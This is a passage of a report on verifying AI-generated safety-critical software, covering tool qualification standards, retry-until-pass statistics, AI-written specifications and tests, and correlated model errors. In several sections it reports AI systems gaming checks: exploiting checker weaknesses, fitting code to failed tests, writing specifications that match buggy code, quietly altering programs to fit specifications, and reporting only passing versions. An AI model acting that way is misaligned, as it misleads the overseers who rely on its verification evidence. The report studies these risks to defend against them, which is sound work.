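According to the report, deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or Class III, although the ordinary software libraries that run them may be in Class I. The report calls for an "appropriate set of requirements" for development tools in Class II, which the team has to work out from existing standards and the report's later chapters. It contains no solution for Class III. A team could argue that its language model belongs in Class II because engineers verify all the code. The table doesn't settle this, because it has no separate entry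 for a tool whose output somebody checks. The table is also based on the assumption that a development tool stops learning before the team uses it.

ISO and IEC are now turning this work into a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. The first part will contain requirements for use alongside the existing safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body. The second is a guidance document, according to the British standards body's *New Work Item Proposal*. The scope of both parts includes AI used to "design, develop and verify" safety-related functions. The 2024 report covered only designing and developing, so the new scope explicitly includes AI reviewers and testers.

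ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, an entry in the Serbian standards catalog, records that the comment period on a committee draft closed on April 11, 2026. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) reports that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. ELISA is a project on using Linux in safety-related systems, and its workshop slides from June 2026 list the appendix as work in progress. If the appendix is kept in the published text, teams may finally have rules written specifically for AI tools, but they would still need to find out whether their industry's regulator accepted those rules.

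### Should AI code face the same checks as human code?

Qt considers the checks applied to human-written code sufficient for AI-generated code. The company promises on its page that such code is "treated identically to human-written code" and must pass the same analysis before release, with no exemptions. Parasoft, which sells static analysis and testing tools, takes a similar position. *AI-Generated Code for Critical Systems*, Aerospace Innovations' announcement of a webinar by two Parasoft product directors, presents the company's solution as combining language models with deterministic tools such as static analysis. Both companies would sell more checkers if customers adopted this view.

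The position has a good basis in the standards. Programmers also make mistakes, work differently from day to day and cannot fully explain how they think, but no standard requires a team to qualify them. The standards instead require other people and tools to verify the work. An error such as a missing "deactivate" signal has the same effect in flight whether a person or an AI made it.

However, a static analyzer performs only a small part of the checks that human-written code receives. Suppose a language model writes code that returns to the wrong steering mode when the pilot switches heading off. Axivion could correctly pass this code if it follows the coding standard and contains no division by zero or faulty array access, because the error is that the code doesn't meet its requirements. An engineer has to find that error in a review or a test, just as with a programmer's code. A policy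 of "the same checks" is therefore defensible if the team keeps all of them, but the phrase is misleading if only the automatic ones remain.

NASA researchers have asked for more in the case of assurance arguments, which are structured explanations of why the evidence shows that a product is safe. They examined proposals to have language models write or assess these arguments. According to a summary by Kirilenko, Parasoft's chief product officer, they reason that language models are built to produce plausible answers and may invent references or misquote regulations. Until repeatable studies show that the models are reliable, the researchers want teams to treat any argument written or assessed this way as experimental and have qualified engineers review it line by line. They also doubt that using the models saves much time, since engineers have to check the text instead of writing it.

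The case for extra caution is stronger for AI-generated assurance arguments than for code. A team can compile code, run it and analyze it with tools whose results don't depend on how convincing the code looks. An assurance argument is mostly prose, so the main check is a person reading it, and fluent writing can make a weak argument harder to spot. Kirilenko accepts that a qualified person must build and approve the final argument. But he expects meaningful time savings from models that are only allowed to restate results from tools such as Parasoft's, and he describes Parasoft's own work on this as experimental.

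Other engineers extend the concern to the whole development process. *Culture Clashes* (2026), an SAE paper on language models in safety engineering, acknowledges that the models have proved useful for writing software. But it says they are prone to errors, and that the artifacts they generate may therefore not meet the strict quality requirements of safety-critical systems. This alone does not refute the vendors' position, since verification is meant to find such artifacts. The errors matter more if the checks become weaker at the same time.

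The vendors' sales arguments suggest how that could happen. Qt advertises that its product, combined with AI, reduces dependence on senior engineers and lets less experienced developers resolve complex findings by themselves. Kirilenko reports NASA's observation that automated pipelines already produce far more code than people alone can review. If a team's output triples while the number of reviewers stays the same, each line gets a third of the attention it did before, although the plan submitted to the regulator may still list the same checks.

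## Does a tool's verdict mean the same when an AI keeps retrying until it passes?

A pass from a verification tool can be weaker evidence for AI-generated code than it was for programmers' code, even if the team checks both equally thoroughly. The team needs to know what share of the passed artifacts are defective, which depends on both the tool's miss rate and how much defective work it receives.

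### How many accepted candidates are defective?

Call each version of an artifact that goes to the tool a candidate. Let *q* be the chance that a candidate is defective and *m* the tool's miss rate, and suppose the tool passes every correct candidate. It then passes a correct candidate with probability 1 − *q* and a defective one with probability *qm*, and rejects everything else. The share of accepted candidates that are defective is therefore

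*qm* / (1 − *q* + *qm*)

A tool with a miss rate of 1 percent accepts 1 in 100 defective candidates. If 5 percent of a careful engineer's submissions are defective, about 1 in 1,900 accepted candidates is defective (0.0005/0.9505). If an AI system attempts a task too hard for it and 99 percent of its candidates are defective, about 1 in 2 accepted candidates is defective (0.0099/0.0199).

The tool works equally well in both cases, because a pass always multiplies the odds of a defect by *m*, which here means dividing them by 100. The odds fall from 1:19 to 1:1,900 for the engineer and from 99:1 to roughly even for the AI system.

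*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a study of how to choose among many AI-generated answers, derives a more general version of this formula. The general version implies a limit on the share of accepted answers that are correct, and more attempts cannot raise that limit.

### What retries change

When the tool rejects a candidate, a script can immediately ask the AI system for another. Suppose each attempt is independent of the ones before it. The accepted candidate then has the same 1 in 2 chance of being defective whether it came first or fiftieth. But retries greatly increase the number of tasks that end with an accepted candidate, as this table shows for *q* = 99 percent and *m* = 1 percent:

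| Attempts allowed | Tasks ending in accepted correct work | Tasks ending in an accepted defect | Tasks with nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 9.1% | 81.8% |
| 50 | 31.9% | 31.5% | 36.6% |
| 200 | 49.3% | 48.9% | 1.8% |
| No limit | 50.3% | 49.7% | 0% |

With one attempt per task, the team knows that it must do 98 percent of the tasks some other way, but with unlimited attempts every task looks finished and about half of the results are defective. Retries do almost no harm when the author is good at the task. For the careful engineer, unlimited attempts raise the share of tasks that end in an accepted defect from 0.050 to 0.053 percent.

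Real projects contain both easy and hard tasks. Suppose an AI system has 900 easy tasks with *q* at 5 percent and 100 hard ones with *q* at 99 percent. If the AI gets one attempt at each, the tool accepts 857 candidates, and about 1 in 600 is defective. If the AI retries each task until it passes, the tool accepts all 1,000, and about 1 in 20 is defective. Nearly all the additional defects come from hard tasks that a single attempt would have left unfinished.

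Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this effect in practice. They had models write small Python programs, accepted the first one for each task that passed a basic set of tests, and used a larger set to find which of those were wrong. One program was supposed to pick the positive numbers from a list but converted decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the basic tests contained only whole numbers. The share of accepted programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts a model had, because the model solved the easy tasks early and kept trying the hard ones.

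They also weighed the harm of a wrong program against the benefit of a correct one. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. When the harm was greater, it was sometimes best not to let the model try at all. In safety-critical work, the harm may be far more than four times the benefit.

The formula assumes, too generously, that the tool never rejects correct work. If a test contains the wrong expected answer, correct code always fails it. A programmer would eventually complain about the test, but an AI system that retries until something passes can only finish by submitting defective code. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study in which coding agents rebuilt old software, reports an audit of its own checks that found 28 faults. Of these, 24 made the checks reject good work and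 2 made them accept bad work. Some checks had pass marks that no program could reach.

### Learning from the tool's feedback

Retries are rarely independent, because most systems give the AI the tool's error messages. *Generating Automotive Code* (Kirchner and Knoll, 2025) describes such a loop for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. A language model writes C++ code, which must compile and pass static analysis and unit tests. If any check fails, the model tries again with an analysis of the errors. Code that passes goes on to a driving simulator, where failures can start another round. The published procedure for the stage before simulation sets no limit on the number of rounds.

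Feedback helps an AI system correct only the faults that the tool reports, and each repair may add a fault that the tool can't detect. The faulty model checker discussed earlier, for example, ignored the transfer of control between pilots. Suppose 1 percent of an AI system's first drafts contain a transfer fault. If the system fixes every reported fault and changes nothing else, 1 percent of the accepted models will still contain one. But if each repair has a 0.5 percent chance of adding a transfer fault, 20 repairs raise the figure to about 10 percent. The tool catches any other kind of fault that a repair adds, so only transfer faults accumulate.

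In the formula, feedback lowers *q* but can raise *m*, because a growing share of the remaining defects are ones the tool is bad at finding. If *q* is 5 percent and *m* rises from 1 to 10 percent, the share of accepted outputs that are defective rises from about 1 in 1,900 to about 1 in 190.

Whether feedback is worthwhile despite the rise in *m* depends mainly on how often the author's work was defective without it. If feedback lowers *q* from 99 to 50 percent while *m* rises tenfold, the share of accepted work that is defective falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 11. An author who starts at 5 percent has much less room to improve, and halving *q* while *m* rises tenfold would make accepted work about five times as likely to be defective.

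This risk also exists before a project starts. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained with imperfect checkers may learn to exploit the checkers' weaknesses. As a related precaution, Kirchner and Knoll advise teams not to tell the model which unit tests failed or how, so that it doesn't write code to fit those particular tests.

### A miss rate measured on engineers' mistakes

A tool usually finds some kinds of defect better than others, so *m* is an average over the kinds it receives. These are the defects that testers thought to plant in qualification tests, or the ones that engineers made in a service history. If an AI system makes different mistakes, the average changes even though the tool is the same.

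Tests of neural network verifiers show how large the change can be. These tools try to prove that a network, such as one that classifies images, gives the right answer for every input within a small range. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at 206 chosen points, which they hid from strong automated searches. A verifier that declared any of these cases safe was wrong, and three of the four they tested did so at least once.

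One was α,β-CROWN, a leading tool in the field. In one of its two modes, it passed 10 of the 206 defective cases, a miss rate of 5 percent. All ten were among the 20 cases with average pooling, a step that replaces each patch of an image with its average value. The fault was in a library whose code relied on a wrong assumption about the spacing of the patches, and its developers have since fixed it.

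Suppose a team had used this version, and 2 percent of its engineers' defective networks contained average pooling. The tool would have missed about 1 percent of the defective networks, and years of service history might have confirmed that rate. If the team then switched to an AI system that used average pooling in 60 percent of its defective networks, the tool would have missed about 30 percent. A tool that has caught all 300 of 300 defects made by engineers probably misses no more than 1 percent of similar defects, but it could miss any share of other kinds.

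AI-written code differs measurably from human code. Bearss (2025), in *Can We Trust LLM-Generated Code?*, compared about 6,000 Python solutions that people wrote before 2022 with about 5,800 from three language models. The two groups differed consistently enough in structure for a program to tell them apart. This shows that a tool's inputs would change with AI-written code, but the study didn't measure correctness, so it doesn't show whether the tool's miss rate would rise or fall.

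Iyengar's data are more directly relevant to the miss rate. The study again used a larger set of tests to identify the wrong programs, this time among 17 models' attempts at HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks. The original tests passed 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, but 31 percent of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. This is probably because a weak model makes obvious mistakes, while a strong model's remaining mistakes involve unusual cases that a short list of tests leaves out.

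The stronger model may still be the better choice. With *m* about 20 times as high, it gives better accepted work if its odds of a defect are more than 20 times lower. In experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, a smaller share of the programs accepted from stronger models were wrong. But a team can't reuse the miss rate it measured with an earlier model, and Iyengar concludes that it must measure the checker again whenever the generator changes.

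These models are all old, and HumanEval's original tests are far weaker than a DO-178C test campaign. The effect would probably be smaller with better tests, but the same reasoning applies to any fixed set of tests.

### How often is AI-written code defective?

Published figures for *q* vary widely with the task. Kirchner and Knoll chose Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, because a car maker can run it on its own computers. In the benchmark results they list, it failed about 12 percent of the HumanEval tasks and about 40 percent of those in a collection covering 40 programming languages. Iyengar reports that one AI agent failed about two-thirds of the time on realistic repairs to large programs.

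In a set of 500 such repairs, Iyengar found 26 that none of 175 AI systems had completed. An AI system that retried one of those 26 until a tool accepted its work would probably deliver a defect.

There is less evidence about safety-related code. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots for C++ programs that calculate checksums, which software uses to detect corrupted data. Umer asked for full compliance with the MISRA C++ rules. The programs were 52 to 69 lines long, and a static analyzer found between 13 and 67 violations in each. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but did not compile.

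By Umer's standard, *q* was 100 percent, but many of the violations were minor. Most of the 18 in ChatGPT's program were in code that only demonstrated the checksums, and one line accounted for 12 of them. When Umer described one of the others to ChatGPT and asked for a correction, it fixed the problem at once. The study covered one small task and chatbots from early 2025, so current models may do much better. The study does show why companies want to put a static analyzer in a repair loop, since a tool can find these faults and a model can easily fix them.

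*Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) found that automotive workflows using generative AI usually include a human reviewer, though some newer ones use several AI agents to reduce human involvement. With a reviewer, the defect rate also depends on how carefully that person checks. If a reviewer catches 90 percent of the defects that the tool passed, the AI system with *q* at 99 percent delivers 1 defect in 11 accepted candidates instead of 1 in 2.

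### Why a pass could come to mean more

The calculation can also favor AI. If a model gets *q* down to 1 percent on routine code and *m* stays at 1 percent, only about 1 accepted candidate in 9,900 is defective, one-fifth the careful engineer's rate. Engineers also fix their code and rerun the tool until it passes, but an AI system can make hundreds of attempts at a task it doesn't understand, long after an engineer would have asked for help.

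Heavy use by AI may also expose a tool's faults sooner. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, three models independently produced identical currency figures that contradicted the study's reference answer. The reference contained a scale factor that was not in the specification. However, the researchers had at first blamed the model for all but one of the 28 faults, and a team that assumes its qualified tool is right may never investigate. Faults found this way are also more likely to be wrong rejections than missed errors, because someone may question a rejection, while a missed error looks like success.

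The strongest argument is that AI may make full mathematical proof practical. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for code and a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, 44 percent in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 27 percent in Lean, a proof assistant. On an older kind of Dafny task, the best success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

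If a proof checker misses only one defect in a million, then even with *q* at 99 percent, about 1 accepted program in 10,000 fails to meet its specification. The AI system can retry many times with little risk. Using such a checker is the best answer to the problem of retries, provided the specification is right and the checker is that reliable.

AI systems can also help write verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest among 13 verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built one of them, vibecheck, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It finished a close second to α,β-CROWN. The organizers counted at least one incorrect result from each of eight other tools, including α,β-CROWN, and none from vibecheck.

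The count of incorrect results combines false "safe" verdicts, which are misses, with invalid counterexamples, which are false alarms. A tool called Agate had 955 incorrect results, partly because a last-minute bug garbled its counterexamples. For most of the problems, nobody knows the right answer, so a false "safe" verdict goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

The contest did include 60 problems in the style of Zhou and colleagues, some with hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45, and vibecheck declared none of those safe. That is a good result, but a tool that misses 2 percent of defects would have about a 40 percent chance of matching it. The problems were also public before the contest.

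Most of these tools analyze a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but the software that runs it rounds its numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing techniques therefore can't rule out faults in the software itself, and provides 912 examples in C to test tools that try to do so.

### Remedies and their costs

Requiring a higher TQL for any tool that checks AI-generated work would probably remove some of the tool's faults, but it wouldn't measure *m*. Moving from TQL-5 to TQL-4 also adds 24 objectives and usually requires the vendor's cooperation. On hard tasks, where *q* is 99 percent, *m* would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 190,000 for the AI system to match the engineer's 1 defect in 1,900. To demonstrate that rate by testing, the team would have to run the tool on more than 560,000 defective artifacts without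 a single miss.

Random and hostile testing addresses the problem more directly. The hidden counterexamples led Zhou and colleagues to a fault that ordinary competition problems had not exposed. Such testing requires expertise, because someone has to design defects difficult for this particular kind of tool.

A team can also measure *m* on its AI system's own mistakes, which takes little work when *q* is high. Suppose the system generates 10,000 candidates for hard tasks and the tool accepts 199. Engineers examine only those 199 and find that 99 are defective. If the rejected candidates were all defective too, the tool passed 99 of 9,900 defective candidates, so *m* is 1 percent. The engineers need a reliable way to judge the 199, and the team has to repeat the measurement when it changes the model, the kind of task or the feedback.

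Adding a second, dissimilar tool can reduce *m* much more than improving the first. If the second tool also misses 1 percent of defects and its misses are unrelated to the first tool's, the defective share of the AI system's accepted work falls from 1 in 2 to about 1 in 100. If it misses half of the defects the first tool misses, the share falls only to 1 in 3.

The choice of tool therefore matters more than the number of tools. NeuralSAT, another verifier that Zhou and colleagues tested, used the same faulty library as α,β-CROWN and in one mode missed all ten cases that α,β-CROWN had missed. A third verifier, PyRAT, missed none of them but proved fewer of the cases without a planted counterexample.

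Using several AI systems as judges has a similar weakness. In Iyengar's data, eight AI judges each assessed 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and on average accepted about half. Six or more judges accepted the same wrong answer a third of the time, compared with the roughly 15 percent expected if their errors were unrelated.

The team can also withhold one check from the AI system and use it only on work that has passed everything else. The system can't adapt to a check whose results it never receives, so the check's miss rate should stay closer to the one the team measured. If 100 hard tasks end in about 50 correct and 50 defective candidates, and the withheld check catches 90 percent of the defective ones, it stops about 45, and engineers take over those tasks.

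The drawback is those 45 tasks, which managers will want to send back to the AI system for another try. If they do, the check becomes part of the retry loop. Even a bare "failed" gives the system some information if it arrives often enough. To keep the check independent, a team has to limit how often it uses the result and replace the test cases from time to time.

The cheapest remedy is to record failed attempts, because the number of failures shows which tasks were hard. In the earlier example with 900 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, the chance that an accepted candidate is defective depends heavily on when it passed:

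| Attempt on which the tool accepted the candidate | Share of these candidates that are defective |
|---|---|
| First | 1 in 600 |
| Second | 1 in 45 |
| Third | 1 in 4 |
| Fourth or later | about 1 in 2 |

A team that stopped after two attempts at each task would finish almost all the easy tasks and accept about 2 defects in total, compared with about 50 if it never stopped. Engineers would have to do the roughly 98 remaining tasks. Real tasks don't divide so sharply into easy and hard, so the right limit would vary, but a candidate that passed on its fortieth attempt deserves a closer review than one that passed on its first.

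The verification tool, rather than the AI system, should keep this record of attempts, because several agents may work on a task in parallel and report only the version that passed. An assessor who receives only the final report can't tell whether it followed 1 attempt or 500.

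## What if the AI also writes the requirements, tests and proof annotations?

A verification tool compares an artifact with a statement of what the artifact should do, such as a requirement, a formal property or an expected test result. Qualification provides evidence that the tool makes this comparison correctly, but not that the statement is correct. If an AI system writes both the artifact and the statement, a tool that works perfectly can still pass a defective artifact.

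### Correct verdicts on the wrong statement

Suppose that an AI system has drawn the flight guidance diagram but left out the "deactivate" signal from heading to navigation, and that it must also supply the evidence that the design is correct.

The AI system first asks the model checker to prove that exactly one steering mode is active after a pilot selects heading. The tool reports "false", so the AI system adds an assumption that pilots select heading only when no steering mode is active. But some steering mode is always active, so the assumption rules out every case in which a pilot selects heading. Engineers call the resulting property vacuous, because it holds only for lack of cases that could violate it. Under the same assumption, the tool could also prove that all five modes come on at once after a pilot selects heading.

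A requirement can also be too narrow. The AI system might require that no two of the roll hold, heading, navigation and approach modes are active together, but omit go-around mode. If the logic leaves go-around active when a pilot selects heading, the model checker will correctly report that the requirement holds.

Tests have a similar weakness. The AI system might read its own code, work out that selecting heading leaves navigation on, and record "both on" as the expected result, so the program would pass the test.

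A higher TQL would not help, because the tool makes no error in any of these cases. Engineers can make the same mistakes, and the standards have several defenses against them.

### How the standards separate author and checker

Under DO-178C's independence rule, a second person or an equivalent tool must do much of the verification at levels A and B. The programmer who wrote the code should not also write the test cases based on low-level requirements. A tester working from the requirement would expect navigation to switch off, so the test would expose the defect.

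Teams must also trace each requirement down to the code and tests, and the code back up to the requirements. If a system requirement mentions go-around and nothing below it does, tracing should reveal the gap. However, a trace link shows only that somebody connected two items. If the AI system links the go-around requirement to its four-mode property, the record will look complete.

Structural coverage is the share of the code's structure that the tests exercise. Level C software needs tests that run every statement. Level B also requires tests that produce every outcome of every decision, and level A adds evidence that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Code that the tests never reach may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that nobody asked for. But the "both on" test produces as much coverage as a correct one.

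For proofs, DO-333 requires the team to describe and justify every assumption, and to check that the formal version of a requirement matches the original. An engineer who had to justify the assumption about selecting heading would probably notice that it can never be true.

### When two engineers use the same model

The independence rule refers to people. Suppose one engineer asks a language model for the mode logic code, and a colleague asks the same model for the tests. Because two people did the work, the team could record that it achieved independence. But the code and the tests may share a misreading, just as they may when a model checks its own code. An assessor could reasonably object that the rule is meant to secure an objective evaluation, although its wording doesn't cover this case.

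The team could instead use models from two companies. Whether that restores independence depends on how often AI-written specifications and tests are wrong and how often different models make the same mistakes.

### How often AI-written specifications pass wrong programs

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs that people had written for programming contests. They gave three models each program and its requirement, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. The specification consists of conditions on the inputs and the result, plus the loop annotations needed for a proof. They then used Frama-C to try to prove that the program met the specification. If the specification is accurate, the proof should fail for every incorrect program.

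| Model that wrote the specifications | Correct programs that passed | Incorrect programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 (25%) | 33 of 903 (3.7%) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 of 500 (16%) | 69 of 903 (7.6%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 (15%) | 83 of 903 (9.2%) |

A pass is useful evidence only if correct programs pass more often than incorrect ones. Correct programs passed about seven times as often as incorrect ones when GPT-5.5 wrote the specifications, but only 1.6 times as often when GPT-5.4-mini wrote them. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, if half of a team's programs were wrong, about 39 percent of those that passed would be wrong. Nothing in the study suggests that Frama-C was at fault.

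Most of the wrong passes occurred because the specification described what the faulty program did instead of what it was required to do. This was true of 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 wrong passes and 48 of GPT-5.4-mini's 83. In the rest, the specification was too weak to expose the bug. The automated procedure that sorted these cases agreed only moderately with human judgment, but the pass counts came directly from the verifier. The models ran with thinking mode off, so they might do better with it on.

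*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) objects that studies of this kind may underrate the models, because a proof can fail even when the specification is right if the prover is too weak. That could explain why so few correct programs passed, but not why incorrect programs passed.

Results were better when the AI system didn't have to write the specification. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), a system received programs and their specifications and tried to prove in Dafny that the programs met them. It proved 72 of 103 correct programs and 5 of 103 programs labeled incorrect.

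A proof that two versions of a condition agree can also miss a misunderstanding if an AI system wrote both. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had language models write Lean specifications for thousands of programming problems. Each specification contained one definition of a correct answer for use in proofs and another that a computer could run on test cases. The researchers proved that the two definitions agreed, and one researcher compared 300 of the specifications with the original problem descriptions. Review and proof together exposed 14 faulty specifications. In 9 of these, the proof had already succeeded because both definitions contained the same error.

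The same team trained two smaller models to write specifications, and experts reviewed 100 of the specifications that had passed every automatic check. Ten were wrong, all because they omitted a limit on the inputs. Omitting a limit is usually safe because the program then has to work for more inputs than necessary, although a correct program may be rejected. Adding too many limits is more dangerous, as in the flight guidance example.

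Completely trivial specifications seem to be uncommon. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 cases in which a model failed to produce a good Dafny specification. Sixty of the specifications were too weak, 51 could not be verified and 4 were trivial.

*Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that a model may also quietly change the program to fit the specification it has written. Existing methods for Java did not check for this. A team can guard against it by comparing the program the tool verified with the one the team meant to verify.

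### Tests that repeat the code's mistakes

Models also copy bugs into tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, asked 11 models to write tests for 318 Java methods with real, documented bugs. One method, which should compare two pieces of text, returned "different" when their content was the same but they were stored as different types. A model that read this code wrote a test that expected "different".

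When the models worked from the buggy code, 3.84 percent of their tests passed on that code and failed on the corrected version, so these tests would flag the fix as an error. Only 0.46 percent did so when the models worked from the corrected code. The share of tests that would expose the bug was 2.98 percent with the buggy code and 8.51 percent with the corrected code. Stronger models may not solve the problem, because the models that wrote the most bug-finding tests from correct code also tended to be misled most often by buggy code. However, all 11 models date from 2025 or earlier.

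Coverage doesn't reveal this. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage could be a fair guide to how many bugs a set of tests would catch when models wrote the tests from correct code, but not when they wrote them from buggy code. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi and Luo, 2026) examined 14,320 AI-written tests, of which 19.7 percent failed to run successfully. Some had the wrong expected result, yet even a failing test can add to coverage. The tests concentrated on normal inputs and neglected unusual ones, as tests written by people also do.

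AI-written tests can still catch more bugs than human-written ones. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), AI-written tests detected 69 percent of 29 real Python bugs, while existing human-written tests detected 17 percent. But the comparison favored the AI, which was given relevant context and wrote its tests around the time of a bug fix, while people had written theirs for general use.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

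On multiple-choice questions, different models often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time, though neither company had announced any connection between them. A team that picks models from two vendors to make errors more independent could end up with a pair like this.

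Programming studies show the same tendency. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 problems in five programming languages. About 66 percent of pairs of programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance, and about 72 percent did so on boundary cases such as the largest allowed input. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. That figure fell to 24 percent when all five programs came from the same model, so mixing models helps but does not make failures independent.

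People working separately can also make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a version of the same missile-defense program without communicating. In a million random tests, multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than independent errors would explain. A later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

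*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Forty-eight programs passed an initial 200 tests and were then run on the million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the agents made the same mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. If one agent had written the code this way and another had calculated the expected test results the same way, the faulty code would have passed the tests.

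Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program caused more than half of all the failures, and two better programs can always outvote it. Without that program, the average before voting would have been about 173, so voting did much less against the mistakes that many agents shared.

The history is good evidence that two people aren't automatically independent, but it doesn't show that two models are as independent as two people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for people. Forecasting is very different from writing flight software, and no comparable figure exists for engineers and models writing requirements and tests for the same system.

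### How well people spot a faulty specification

DO-333 relies on someone noticing a bad assumption. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people read formal specifications. It asked 62 participants whether certain rules would always let a robot team win capture the flag. They chose among three answers and were right 45 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. They tended to approve specifications, so they did worse on faulty ones than on valid ones. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher but were often overconfident. Only 13 participants had that background, so the overall average is weak evidence of how trained avionics reviewers would perform.

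The title of *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) states a similar finding for conditions that a language model attaches to code. AI help may not fix this, since *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports that language models worsened requirements inspection.

Careful expert review can do much better. In the *AuXSpec* project, the reviewer, working without AI help, caught 12 of the 14 known specification errors. One of the two missed errors was in a clause of the form "if *i* is less than *n*, then A holds exactly when B holds". Lean grouped the symbols differently from the way a person would read them, so the condition rejected every possible answer. The text looked right, and the fault was found only during the attempt to prove it, which is why review and proof work better together than either does alone.

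### Keeping people in charge of the requirements

The most direct remedy is for people to write the most important statements themselves. A specification written before the code can't contain bugs copied from the code. In Kirchner and Knoll's automotive system, the user supplies the specification, including mathematical conditions on inputs and outputs.

Writing every formal property by hand is slow, which is one reason to use AI. As a compromise, engineers could write the top-level requirements and a set of concrete cases, and the AI system could write the formal version. For example, if navigation is on and a pilot selects heading, the property must accept "only heading on" and reject "heading and navigation on". *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) used test cases this way and found weak conditions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written and the Dafny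 verifier had accepted. Engineers can probably judge a concrete case more reliably than they can judge a formula, but somebody has to think of the case. If no case mentions go-around, the cases will not expose the error in the four-mode requirement.

### Checking for vacuous properties

A model checker can test for vacuity by looking for a run in which the property's condition occurs. In the flight guidance example, it would find no run in which a pilot selects heading. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces an efficient version of this check to a 2001 paper and reports that it is now a standard step in commercial model checkers. AI systems write properties that need this check. *LASA* (2025) gives the example of a hardware property about what happens when a counter exceeds 1, which would hold trivially if the counter were stuck at 0 or 1.

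The check takes little effort, so teams should run it on every AI-written property. But it catches only assumptions that rule out every run. If a property assumed that pilots never select heading mode during an approach, many runs would remain, so it would pass the check. The assumption would still hide any defect in how heading mode replaces approach mode.

### Seeding defects to test the tests

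A stronger check is to put known defects into the design and see whether the properties or tests catch them. In the flight guidance diagram, heading, navigation and approach each send four "deactivate" signals. Starting from a correct diagram, the team could delete one of these 12 signals at a time and rerun the proof. The four-mode requirement would catch 9 of the deletions but miss the three involving signals to go-around, which would show the team that the requirement omits that mode.

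Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) automated this for hardware designs in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*. They planted 20 faults per round and sent the undetected ones back to a language model, which then strengthened its properties. For six of seven designs, the final properties caught 90 to 100 percent of the valid faults. For the seventh, a memory controller, they caught only 37 percent, partly because some timing faults had no visible effect within the number of steps the tool explored. *MutDafny* (2025) applies the same idea to Dafny specifications.

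This method has a serious weakness when the AI system has read the code. Suppose the diagram already lacks the signal from heading to navigation, and the AI system has written tests that expect both modes to stay on. The team deletes each of the remaining 11 signals in turn, and the tests may well detect all 11 deletions. The score would then be 100 percent despite the original defect, because seeded defects measure only whether the tests detect changes to the present design. The team needs expected results from another source to find out whether that design is right.

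### Separating the models

One such source is a second AI system that never reads the code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests written after the code tend to repeat its assumptions, and it recommends keeping specification, code and tests apart. The separation has to be strict. Wang, Chen and colleagues had each model work out the expected behavior from the requirement before reading the program. Across the three models, the number of accurate specifications for incorrect programs rose only from 676 to 680, out of 2,709 attempts.

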